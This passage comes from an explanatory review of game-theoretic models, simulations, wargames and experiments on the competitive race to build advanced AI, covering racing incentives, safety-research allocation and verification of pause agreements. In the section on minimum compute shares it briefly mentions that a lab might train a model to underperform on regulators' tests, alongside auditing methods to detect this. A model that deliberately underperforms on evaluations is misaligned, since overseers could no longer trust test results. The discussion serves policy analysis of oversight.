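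In a model with two firms, the extra growth from racing is worth more than the danger if racing brings a disaster risk of less than 5% a year. An agreement to hold back can't last in that case, because a firm that breaks it does at least as well as it would if both raced, and both racing is already better for it than both holding back.

Between 5% and 10%, both firms would be better off pacing, but either pacing or racing can last. Racing can last because a leader whose rival will race regardless gives up 10 points of growth by slowing to half speed, which is more than the risk it avoids. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is slightly ahead of its rival. The leader gets 0.345 per unit of its initial profit if it races from the start, and 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up and the rival keeps racing. Their formulas imply about 0.370 if the rival also slows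 down after catching up. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do once they are level, much as in a trust dilemma.

Above 10%, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Constant racing by both firms is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.

Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. If the threshold rose at 80% of the maximum speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%, because the firms would then give up little growth by pacing. Safety research could therefore make restraint more likely as well as making AI safer. But the firms in the model don't pay for that research or choose how much of it to do, so the model can't be used to predict a lab's safety share.

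Restraint also has to start early. If the leader is already far above the threshold, its existing models stay dangerous throughout a pause, and safety takes a long time to catch up. In that case, the leader keeps racing even when both firms follow the pacing strategy. When the leader slows down, it lets its rival draw level, which would be hard for a government to accept in a military race. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but they built the model for companies that care only about profit. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would be easier to restrain.

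Secrecy makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them after a fixed delay. A firm can then speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival finds out and responds. Pacing fails at any delay if the disaster risk is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any delay if the risk is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, pacing can survive only up to a maximum delay. With the same growth figures, a disaster risk of 6% and firms that discount future profits by 25% a year, the formula gives a maximum of about 13 months. At a risk of 5.5%, it is about 6 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models.

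### A disaster that hits leader and follower alike

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two states are each ready to deploy AGI, and the one that does so first pays an investment cost *I*. With probability π the AI is aligned and produces a value *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them *D*. Their expected results are:

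leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. A state prefers to lead when *V* exceeds *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)π), however bad the disaster would be.

For example, suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), the chance of alignment is 80%, the investment is 10 and the disaster cost is 400. A state prefers leading to following once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but it expects to gain from deploying AGI only if it is worth more than 112.5. If AGI is worth 60, the leader expects −42 and the follower −80, so each state tries to deploy first even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 112.5 the "suicide region". Doubling the disaster cost raises the top of the range to 212.5 and leaves the bottom unchanged.

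The comparison leaves out the case in which neither state deploys. Both would then get 0, which is much better than −42, so a state that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. The example is a trust dilemma, and Tan analyzes the equilibrium in which neither state trusts the other. The danger cancels out in the same way in the RAND tables, where a state facing a racer gains 2 points by racing, whether the danger subtracts 1 point or 4. Tan answers that the RAND model describes the time before a race, while his describes a race already underway, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. That may be right for the last weeks before a rival deploys. For earlier stages, Tan assumes, without showing why, that an agreement would fail.

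The size of the disaster does matter if a state thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If it gives its own AI an 80% chance of being aligned and the rival's 70%, leading becomes more attractive by a tenth of *D*, or 40 points in the example. The worse the state expects the disaster to be, the more eager it is to race. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Each rival may sincerely believe that its own AI would be safer, though at most one of them can be right.

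Tan's main remedies change what the states could win or lose. One is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys AGI without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to make a state wait until deployment benefits the two countries taken together, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay that. The other is to share the prize, of which the follower would need to receive about 47% in the example. Competing labs already share a market, but it is harder to see how two armies would share a decisive advantage.

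### How long the race is expected to last

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race in which developers earn a little each round and the first to finish wins a large prize. Developers adopt whichever strategy has been succeeding instead of calculating the best response. One strategy is to always take precautions, which costs money and time. Another is to never take them and work *s* times as fast. A third is to start with precautions and then copy what the opponent did in the previous round. A developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

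The share of careless developers depends heavily on the length of the race. When careless developers were 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and had a 75% chance of disaster, they made up 81% of the population in races of 100 rounds. In two examples with races of a million rounds, they made up 13% and 20%. In a short race, a careless developer takes the lead in the first round, and an opponent that then copies it can't catch up. In a long race, the final prize is small compared with the total earned along the way, so an opponent that starts out safe and then copies a careless developer loses little by its safe start.

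For short races, Han and colleagues derive two thresholds for the risk of disaster. When the risk is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% at a speed *s* of 1.5, everyone does better if all developers are safe. But safe behavior spreads only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78% at the same speed. The 3 appears because a careless developer wins three times as much as a careful one over two races, one against a careless opponent and one against a careful opponent. The careless developer wins half a prize in the first and a whole prize in the second, while the careful developer wins nothing and then half a prize. Between 33% and 78%, developers drift toward carelessness, which is worse for all of them, and adding more teams widens this range.

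The percentages are not estimates for real AI. In this model, a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, so careless development can be the better choice for everyone even at a 30% risk. If a disaster also harmed careful developers, safety would be worthwhile at much lower risks.

A repeated version of the RAND model supports the point about timing. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, each state earns a return on its ordinary AI progress. A state can resist racing if the normal pace earns it enough extra in each round. With the numbers from the prisoner's dilemma table, it needs an extra 0.11 points if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in a round, and a full point if the chance is 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that announcing AGI is close could speed up the race and weaken precautions.

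### What rivals know about each other

Secrecy makes the world more dangerous in Fudenberg and Koh's model but safer in *Racing to the Precipice*, because the two models deal with different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable everyone is before making their only choice, so they can tell whether cutting corners could win the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm learns whether the other has sped up and can respond, which discourages both from speeding up.

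Even knowledge of capabilities raises the danger only under certain conditions. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, so a small lead no longer guarantees victory. A parameter *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead in performance matters. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 5 and a 99% chance if *m* is 50.

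States that know each other's capabilities may find that the race is close or lopsided. If two equally capable states see a rival's success as no better than a disaster, the model's equations give a safety level of 2/*m*. With *m* = 5, that is 40%, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If one state is a full point more capable, the leader chooses a safety level of about 98% and the laggard 25%, and the chance of disaster falls to about 17%.

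Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are less risky when both sides know each other's capabilities than when each side knows only its own, unless decisiveness is high. When it is high, two equal rivals cut almost every precaution, and with *m* = 50 their safety level falls to 4%.

They cite the atomic bomb as a case where a mistaken belief in a close race increased the danger. The United States put speed first partly because it was unsure how much progress Germany had made. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

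According to Tan, a leader can take its time if monitoring shows that its rival is years from deploying AGI. But if monitoring shows that the rival is nearly ready, a state that expects to lose everything by coming second may rush out an unsafe system first. This is less likely when the loser keeps something. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't use the technology unless it catches up.

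| Model | What rivals learn | Effect on danger |
|---|---|---|
| *Racing to the Precipice* | Each other's capability, when the best performer always wins | Usually higher |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Each other's capability, when luck also matters | Lower, unless small leads are decisive |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Whether the other firm has sped up | Lower at middling levels of risk |
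| Tan | How close the other state is to deployment | Lower early on, possibly higher at the end |

Inspectors could therefore do the most good if they confirmed that a lab had kept to an agreed speed but did not reveal exactly how capable its models are. This will be difficult, because the tests that would show that a lab had secretly sped up also measure capability. Katzke and Futerman describe a similar problem in arms control, where inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also reveal military secrets.

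## Simulations that put numbers on the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much competition speeds labs up. He simulates three competing labs and compares them with the same labs under a common rule that limits every developer equally. In two companion papers, he uses the same simulation to study who should give up compute for safety research and how long the United States and China could keep an agreement to pause. Most of his inputs are assumptions or the judgments of a single group of forecasters, so his results are not forecasts.

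### From compute to catastrophe

The simulation covers the takeoff, which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. An index of capability rises from 0 to 1 over that period. At full speed, a lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

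Four quantities change as the months pass:

- Compute doubles every six months, whatever the labs do.
- Capability rises at a speed equal to the productivity of research times the square root of the compute that the lab spends on it. Productivity grows tenfold over the takeoff because better models help with the research.
- Safety knowledge grows by 0.086 units a month at the 5% safety share. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so a lab that quadruples the share learns 1.5 times as fast.
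- Hazard is the chance per month that people lose control of AI, given that they haven't already. It depends on how capable the current models are and on how fast capability is rising, and safety knowledge shrinks it.

The last of these follows the formula

hazard = (danger of current models + danger per advance × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 units of knowledge, which cuts all later hazard to 36% of what it would have been. The total hazard over the takeoff is *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). For a lab at full speed, *H* is 1.39, so the chance is 75%. Three quarters of that hazard comes in the upper half of the capability range, which the lab crosses in the last three months.

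If a lab halves its research share to 25%, its speed at first falls by 29%, but it reaches the later stages with more compute, so the takeoff lasts only four months longer, 22.1 months in total. The extra time lets safety knowledge build up before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also prolongs the use of models that are already somewhat dangerous. With Gan's inputs, the gain in knowledge outweighs the added risk, so delay makes the world safer.

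### What a lab needs in return for a month's delay

Suppose one of three evenly matched labs considers reaching advanced AI a month later while its rivals carry on. The delay would reduce the value of its future profits by 0.25%, because they are discounted at 3% a year. It would also lower the lab's chance of winning commercial leadership from 33.3% to about 31.7%, because each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08.

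Gan sets the winner's prize at three times the value that every surviving lab keeps. With a one-in-three chance of winning, a lab has an expected value of 3 × 1/3 + 1 = 2. Reducing that chance by 1.67 percentage points lowers the expected value by 3 × 0.0167 = 0.05, or 2.5%. With discounting included, the month lowers it by 2.75%.

In return, the lab gets a safer world, but one lab's delay reduces the industry's hazard by only a third as much as a delay by all three. The other two labs benefit as well, and the first lab ignores their benefit, which is the hazard externality. It therefore accepts the month only if a delay by everyone would cut total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. For *N* labs the condition is

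hazard cut by a month's delay ≥ *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage of a month's head start (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). Under a common rule all the labs arrive later together. Nobody's odds change and the whole reduction in hazard counts, so only discounting is left.

| Hazard cut needed for a month's delay | Racing lab | Lab in a contest that ignores speed | Common rule |
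|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Hazard externality | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0 |
| Contest | 7.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8.25% | 0.75% | 0.25% |

Each extra month of delay removes less hazard than the one before, at least in the baseline. Labs keep delaying until another month would remove less hazard than the total in their column.

### Racing labs and a common rule

| | Research share of compute | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
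|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, contest ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule is the research share that maximizes the labs' joint profits. It comes close to a ban on capability research, and the labs reach the end of the takeoff under it only because compute keeps doubling. By month 69 total compute has grown almost 3,000-fold, and 0.06% of it is more than three times what a full-speed lab uses for research at the start. Labs that could do so little research might not keep buying chips at that rate. The version that allows a year's delay is closer to what a government might try, and it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

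The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on which force Gan removes first. Making the contest ignore speed lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share is about 65%. The two forces multiply each other because a lab that counts only a third of the danger demands three times as much safety in return for anything it gives up, including its odds of winning.

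The hazard cut that each lab demands is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that firms move faster when there are more of them, but their firms divide a fixed pool of resources, while each of Gan's labs brings its own compute. Gan also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

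One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than all labs slowing down together. If a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. If the lab cuts its share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if every lab did the same.

Forcing every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety research lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%. The labs respond by raising capability research to 75% of compute, which leaves none for customers. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4.1%. Gan makes the same argument about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can make each month less dangerous but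 gives no lab a reason to slow down.

The simulated lab abandons its customers to race because Gan gives labs no income during the takeoff, so they lose nothing by turning customers away. Real labs pay for their chips partly with income from customers and would probably not go so far. Gan also fixes the safety share himself, so the simulation can't show whether competition lowers it.

### Publishing every finding

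In the simulation, one way to slow the three labs without limiting their research is for each to publish its capability findings as soon as it has them. All three then always work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and there is no longer a race.

The hazard externality disappears too. When one lab cuts its research, it slows the shared frontier. This removes a third as much hazard as an equal cut by all three labs, but it also delays the lab's own arrival by only a third as much. The lab therefore faces the same trade-off as under the common rule, and accepts a month's delay in return for a 0.25% cut in hazard. Average research falls to the same 0.06%.

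In practice, publication would fall short of this. If labs published after a few months, the discoverer would have a head start until then, which would bring back part of the contest. Labs could also keep their best research private. Published findings would reach foreign rivals too, which this version of the model leaves out. Letting people download a finished AI model doesn't have the same effect as publishing research, since its maker can keep the methods secret and stay ahead on the next one.

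### Inputs that drive the results

The 18 months and the 75% in the racing row are inputs taken from the AI Futures Project, whose researchers described themselves as highly uncertain and gave the figures "for the sake of example". In the same example, there are three companies, and a system of outside risk assessors would lower the danger to about 40%. Gan worked out how fast safety knowledge grows by adding his own assumption that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would also lower the danger to about 40%.

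The importance of the contest is also partly assumed. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, then chose the value of a head start that makes this an equilibrium. The 7.5% is what was left to explain after discounting and the hazard externality, not a measurement. If labs spend half their compute on research because they think the danger is small, the calculation would still attribute that choice to the contest.

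Gan reran the model with other inputs:

| Inputs | Risk with racing | Risk with a common rule | Contest's average share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 6% | 65% |
| Full-speed risk of 25% | 25% | 4% | 44% |
| 36-month takeoff, contest refitted | 75% | 4% | 69% |
| 36-month takeoff, contest unchanged | 66% | 4% | 66% |
| 9-month takeoff, contest unchanged | 77% | 10% | 66% |

In every row, a common rule is much safer than racing. The contest's role is less certain, because it explains less than half of the gap once the full-speed risk is 25%. The speed of the race also depends heavily on the value of a head start. Halving that value lowers the research share from 50% to 8%, and doubling it raises the share to its maximum of 95%.

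For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no value of a head start makes a 50% research share an equilibrium. The same total risk is concentrated in fewer months, so getting through them quickly avoids more of it, and a lab whose rivals choose 50% does better by going at full speed or almost stopping. Gan instead keeps the baseline value of a head start, and the labs then race at 95%. This is a reasonable fix, but the problem affects plausible takeoff lengths, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months. The fit also fails when the risk at full speed is below about 12%. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although they don't ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff, and the answers would presumably be higher if they did.

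The case for slowing down depends entirely on safety research making progress. If time brought no safety knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger, so racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require it. If knowledge grew at three quarters of the baseline rate, racing labs would move at full speed and face an 89% risk, while a common rule would still reduce it to 7%.

### Whether customers or research should give up compute

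*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the losses from taking extra compute for safety from customers with the losses from taking it from capability research. In the simulation, a regulator controls a single lab. It is allowed to reduce the services the lab's customers receive during the takeoff by up to 11.5%, or about two months' worth, and to delay any level of capability by up to a year.

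Raising safety research from 5% to 15% by cutting customers' share from 45% to 35% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, and every new model still arrives on time.

A percentage point taken from research instead cuts hazard by 25% more, because the delay gives safety knowledge time to grow. But customers wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff, when the lab no longer needs chips for capability research and can turn them over to customers. Counting both delays, customers lose 68% more in services than if the point were taken from them directly, so taking it from customers reduces hazard more for the same loss of services.

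This changes if the freed chips can't serve customers, perhaps because they are in data centers designed for training. Taking a point of compute from research then costs 6% less than taking one from customers, and still removes more hazard. The two break even when customers can use 63.5% of compute after the takeoff.

The timing of safety research affects risk more than the source of its compute. Gan's best plan that takes compute only from customers puts more than a third of all compute into safety research at the start and returns to 5% halfway up the capability range, which lowers the risk to 51%. Early findings reduce risk at every later stage, and customers lose less while compute is scarce and models are weaker. Taking compute from other research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

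The advice on who should pay does not survive changed inputs:

- A lab that already puts more than about 64% of its compute into research should take the extra from there, because each point then delays it less. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That includes free users, so the true research share could be on either side of the line.
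- The answer depends on how quickly extra compute loses value to customers. Gan uses a square root. With a fourth root research should pay in both cases, and with a power of three quarters customers should.
- If the regulator may sacrifice more than about 30% of customer services, research becomes the cheaper source even when customers can use all the freed chips, because they have so little compute left to give.

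The case for spending early on safety is more robust. Early spending lowers the risk under every hazard assumption Gan tries, though by as little as half a point when the risk is already small. Spending later could work better only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the takeoff.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project proposes that labs use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. Auditors with the same access as privileged employees would check both shares, including whether the customer compute really serves outsiders. A lab could cheat by paying another company to generate training data with the lab's model and then buying the data back, so labs would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on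 customers' data.

Auditors would check the safety share mainly by confirming that labs had published their results and code, except code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask to withhold more, but auditors would see the full records and make sure that labs still published any advance in capability. The minimum share would start at about 5% and rise to 25% if the arrangement produced safety results without much capability progress. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a lab might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models.

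Regulators would also test unreleased models and adjust the minimums if capabilities rose too fast. A lab might train a model to do badly on those tests. Auditors could train it further on the same tasks to bring out what it can do, and search the lab's records for signs of tampering.

The AI Futures Project ran the proposal through its forecasting model, assuming that published safety work would speed up capabilities as much as another 5% of compute. Most of the added time came at relatively low capability levels, before the stage its researchers most want to slow. Gan's formula suggests a delay of roughly 10 to 15 months. Takeoff would last about 33 months instead of 18 at a 5% research share, and about 28 months at an effective 10%, which includes the speedup from safety work.

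The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes thresholds instead of fixed shares. Regulators would identify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. They would intervene only if a lab passed a threshold, pushing it to move compute and staff toward customers, new applications or safety. This would spare harmless research, but it works only if somebody notices in time that a lab has passed a threshold.

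All these rules would bind American labs but not Chinese ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower that starts six months behind, keeps racing and learns about safety half as fast, then tests several rules for the leading country. The results depend heavily on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, for example by using its AI for defense.

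| Rule in the leading country | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if the follower stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 70% customers, 25% safety, 5% research | 41% | 86% |
| Only older models may help with research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |

The minimum shares do best, and the follower causes about three quarters of the danger that remains in the 41% case. The ceiling does worst because it slows the leader near the end, when the follower can catch up and two very dangerous programs run at once. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk ceiling the ideal policy because it saves time for the end, when more capable AI could help with safety research. Safety research never becomes more productive in Gan's simulation, so it probably underestimates the ceiling's benefit.

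The foreign race also removes much of the benefit of a common rule at home. At a 0.06% research share, the follower would overtake the leader in about 14 months. The best constant share that keeps the lead is 2.5%. Without extra safety research, that share leaves a 57% risk, compared with 6% when there is no foreign rival.

### Whether an agreement with China could last

If both countries paused for a year while continuing safety research, the global risk would fall from 80% to 27%. A two-year pause would reduce it to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. Without that assumption, the risk with a two-year pause would be 79%.

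Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's proposal for a much longer delay, which would put off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making labs more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. According to Gan, the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each would need to know that it could respond in time if the other secretly resumed.

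Gan's test is whether one side can detect a secret advance and restart its own program before the cheater catches up. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating one year into the agreement needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to notice would be quick enough at the start of the agreement but too slow a year later.

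In Gan's example, inspections deter countries from cheating on a joint pause if the chance of catching a cheat in time is above about 32%. The pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, both countries go back to racing. With a chance *p* of being caught, cheating is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, compared with 2.5 for keeping to the pause.

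Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every cheat, but as the time to respond shrinks, they must look harder to keep the chance of catching one at 32%. At the start, this inspection reduces each country's payoff by 0.86. By month 18.9, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months, the reduction reaches 1.5, which is everything a country gains by pausing instead of racing. After that, at least one country would prefer to race.

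| Change | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute | Never holds |

The date varies widely between versions, but in every version that gives a country any time to respond, it has less time after two years than at the start. A longer lead would help, but against a follower with equal compute that copies nothing, the leader would need to be at least 11.6 months ahead for an agreement to begin. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months, while Anthropic thinks tighter controls on chips and copying might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

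The baseline date is weak evidence about the 2040 plan, because Gan's countries pause when AI has just automated coding, while the plan has them pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader but still finishes the takeoff behind it, because once ahead, it has no one to copy. Gan's example nevertheless treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat.

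The example also assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, compared with 80% in the rest of the simulation. When Gan uses 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so the follower has no reason to fear the leader's response. Its threat to restart becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. When he uses the lower full-speed risk of 25%, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the countries would stop paying for inspections within days.

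## Experiments, wargames and races in other fields

The models and simulations assume that racers work out what serves them best, but real people may be more cautious or more reckless. Researchers have paid volunteers to race each other, asked experts to role-play governments and labs, and studied scientists, airlines and garages under real pressure. Only some of this work compares people with strong reasons to race to people with weaker ones.

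### Volunteers racing for a £2 prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found few earlier experiments in which people raced to develop a technology and going faster meant taking more risk. They recruited volunteers online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more points. Races lasted at least five rounds and averaged about nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

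The winner could then lose everything. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

A single Unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race it carried a risk of only 10%, even in the group with the highest maximum. But if both players always chose Unsafe, neither got ahead and both faced the full risk. The rules imply these average earnings for each player:

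| Maximum risk | Points if both always choose Safe | Points if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices by real players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

The last column covers the 338 people in the main analysis, from the second round on. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference to how often they chose Unsafe, although it cut the expected payoff of two reckless players by three quarters. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would lead players to choose more safely. Players' general appetite for risk also had no effect on their choices, though the researchers had expected one.

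The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had just done so, which resembles the copying strategy in Han's earlier model of the race. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. Chance would produce a pattern that strong about one time in 20 in one version of the analysis and one time in nine in another. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the pattern leaned the other way.

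Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that a link between one move and the next doesn't prove that the first caused the second. Every player also had a rival, so the results don't show how much risk the same people would have taken alone.

A reckless winner also risked only its own earnings and could not hurt its rival or anyone else. In an AI race, recklessness could harm the rival and other people too. That might make some players more careful, but it would not affect a player who cared only about its own score.

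### Experts playing governments and labs

A wargame can include shared disasters, along with spying, treaties and elections. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* that three of the researchers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, divided into teams for the United States, China and two technology companies. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

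Each turn represented two years. A team could take two political actions and had to divide its AI research between projects that made AI more capable and projects that made it safer. It could keep its choices secret. If a team reached the most advanced level of AI, a roll of the dice helped decide whether the system was safe, and an unsafe system usually led to a bad ending for everyone.

Companies trying to reach that level put most of their research into capability. Near the end, they rushed to do the safety work they had skipped and tried to persuade governments or rivals to share the cost. Meanwhile, they spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay over safety concerns, and no team took it.

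Other events recurred:

- Teams stole each other's models and research secrets, and good computer security often decided who came out ahead.
- The side in second place often attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and when one did, somebody usually cheated.
- Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate, and pausing before the most advanced AI often helped.

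The games also provide evidence on whether states or companies drive the race. In most games, governments raced through their companies by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority, governments raced each other directly. Companies also raced on their own, especially when governments left them alone, and cut more corners near the end than either government did. They almost always raced when all research was public, whereas in Gan's simulation, publishing every finding ends the contest. The players presumably still saw an advantage in being first to use what everyone knew, while Gan assumes there is none.

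These games are a poor guide to how often any of these things would happen. The three facilitators had helped design the game, and they worked partly from memory, with written reports on 17 of the 43 games. They made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, to show players that it might outpace the players' own expectations. They also designed the game so that companies would get ahead of any government that didn't act early, because regulators have often been slow to catch up with new technologies. Governments' slowness in the games is therefore partly a product of the rules. Most players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans, so their portrayal of Chinese officials as cautious about safety is weak evidence of how real officials would behave. Players also faced no real consequences for releasing a dangerous AI.

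Role-play is more useful for finding moves that a formal model leaves out. In Gan's model, the follower keeps racing or cheats on a pause, but it never sabotages the leader's data centers. A government planning an agreement should consider sabotage, even though its probability can't be estimated from 43 games.

### Scientists racing to publish first

Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, have real careers at stake when they race. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Most structures in the archive come from university or company scientists, who compete to get credit for being first.

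To find a protein's structure, a scientist grows a crystal of it, passes X-rays through the crystal and builds a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals and more careful modeling take time. Hill and Stein combined three objective measures from the archive into a quality score: how fine the detail is, how well the model predicts data the scientist set aside, and how many of its bond angles are unrealistic. Nobody has a comparable score for the safety of an AI model.

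Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each scientist expected. Because promising proteins should attract more teams, they estimated how promising each protein had looked before anyone solved it. They measured promise by predicting how often other scientists would cite the finished work, based on facts such as the protein's type, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of promise were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. These figures count only races in which the losing team had already submitted its structure when the winner's came out, so they miss teams that gave up earlier.

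Scientists finished the more promising structures over two months sooner, but their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

Promising proteins might be harder to solve. Adjusting for the molecules' size and complexity barely changed the results, but some kinds of difficulty are hard to measure. Hill and Stein therefore used structural genomics groups as a comparison. These publicly funded teams map a wide variety of proteins to make later discoveries easier. Only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with over 80% of other scientists' structures, so they have less reason to worry about coming second.

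If promising proteins are harder, they should be harder for both ordinary labs and the publicly funded groups. As an invented example, suppose that quality fell by 0.7 points between the least and most promising proteins in ordinary labs, but by only 0.3 in the publicly funded groups. Difficulty could then explain 0.3 points of the drop in ordinary labs, and stronger incentives to race would explain the other 0.4. Hill and Stein did find a steeper drop in ordinary labs. The comparison would still mislead if the publicly funded groups were especially good at difficult proteins for some other reason, such as better equipment.

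In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked scientists in several fields about projects and randomly varied how competitive each project seemed. Scientists who believed a project was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Because only the perceived competition changed, this is the most direct evidence that racing itself reduces care, although the scientists were only saying what they would do and had nothing at stake.

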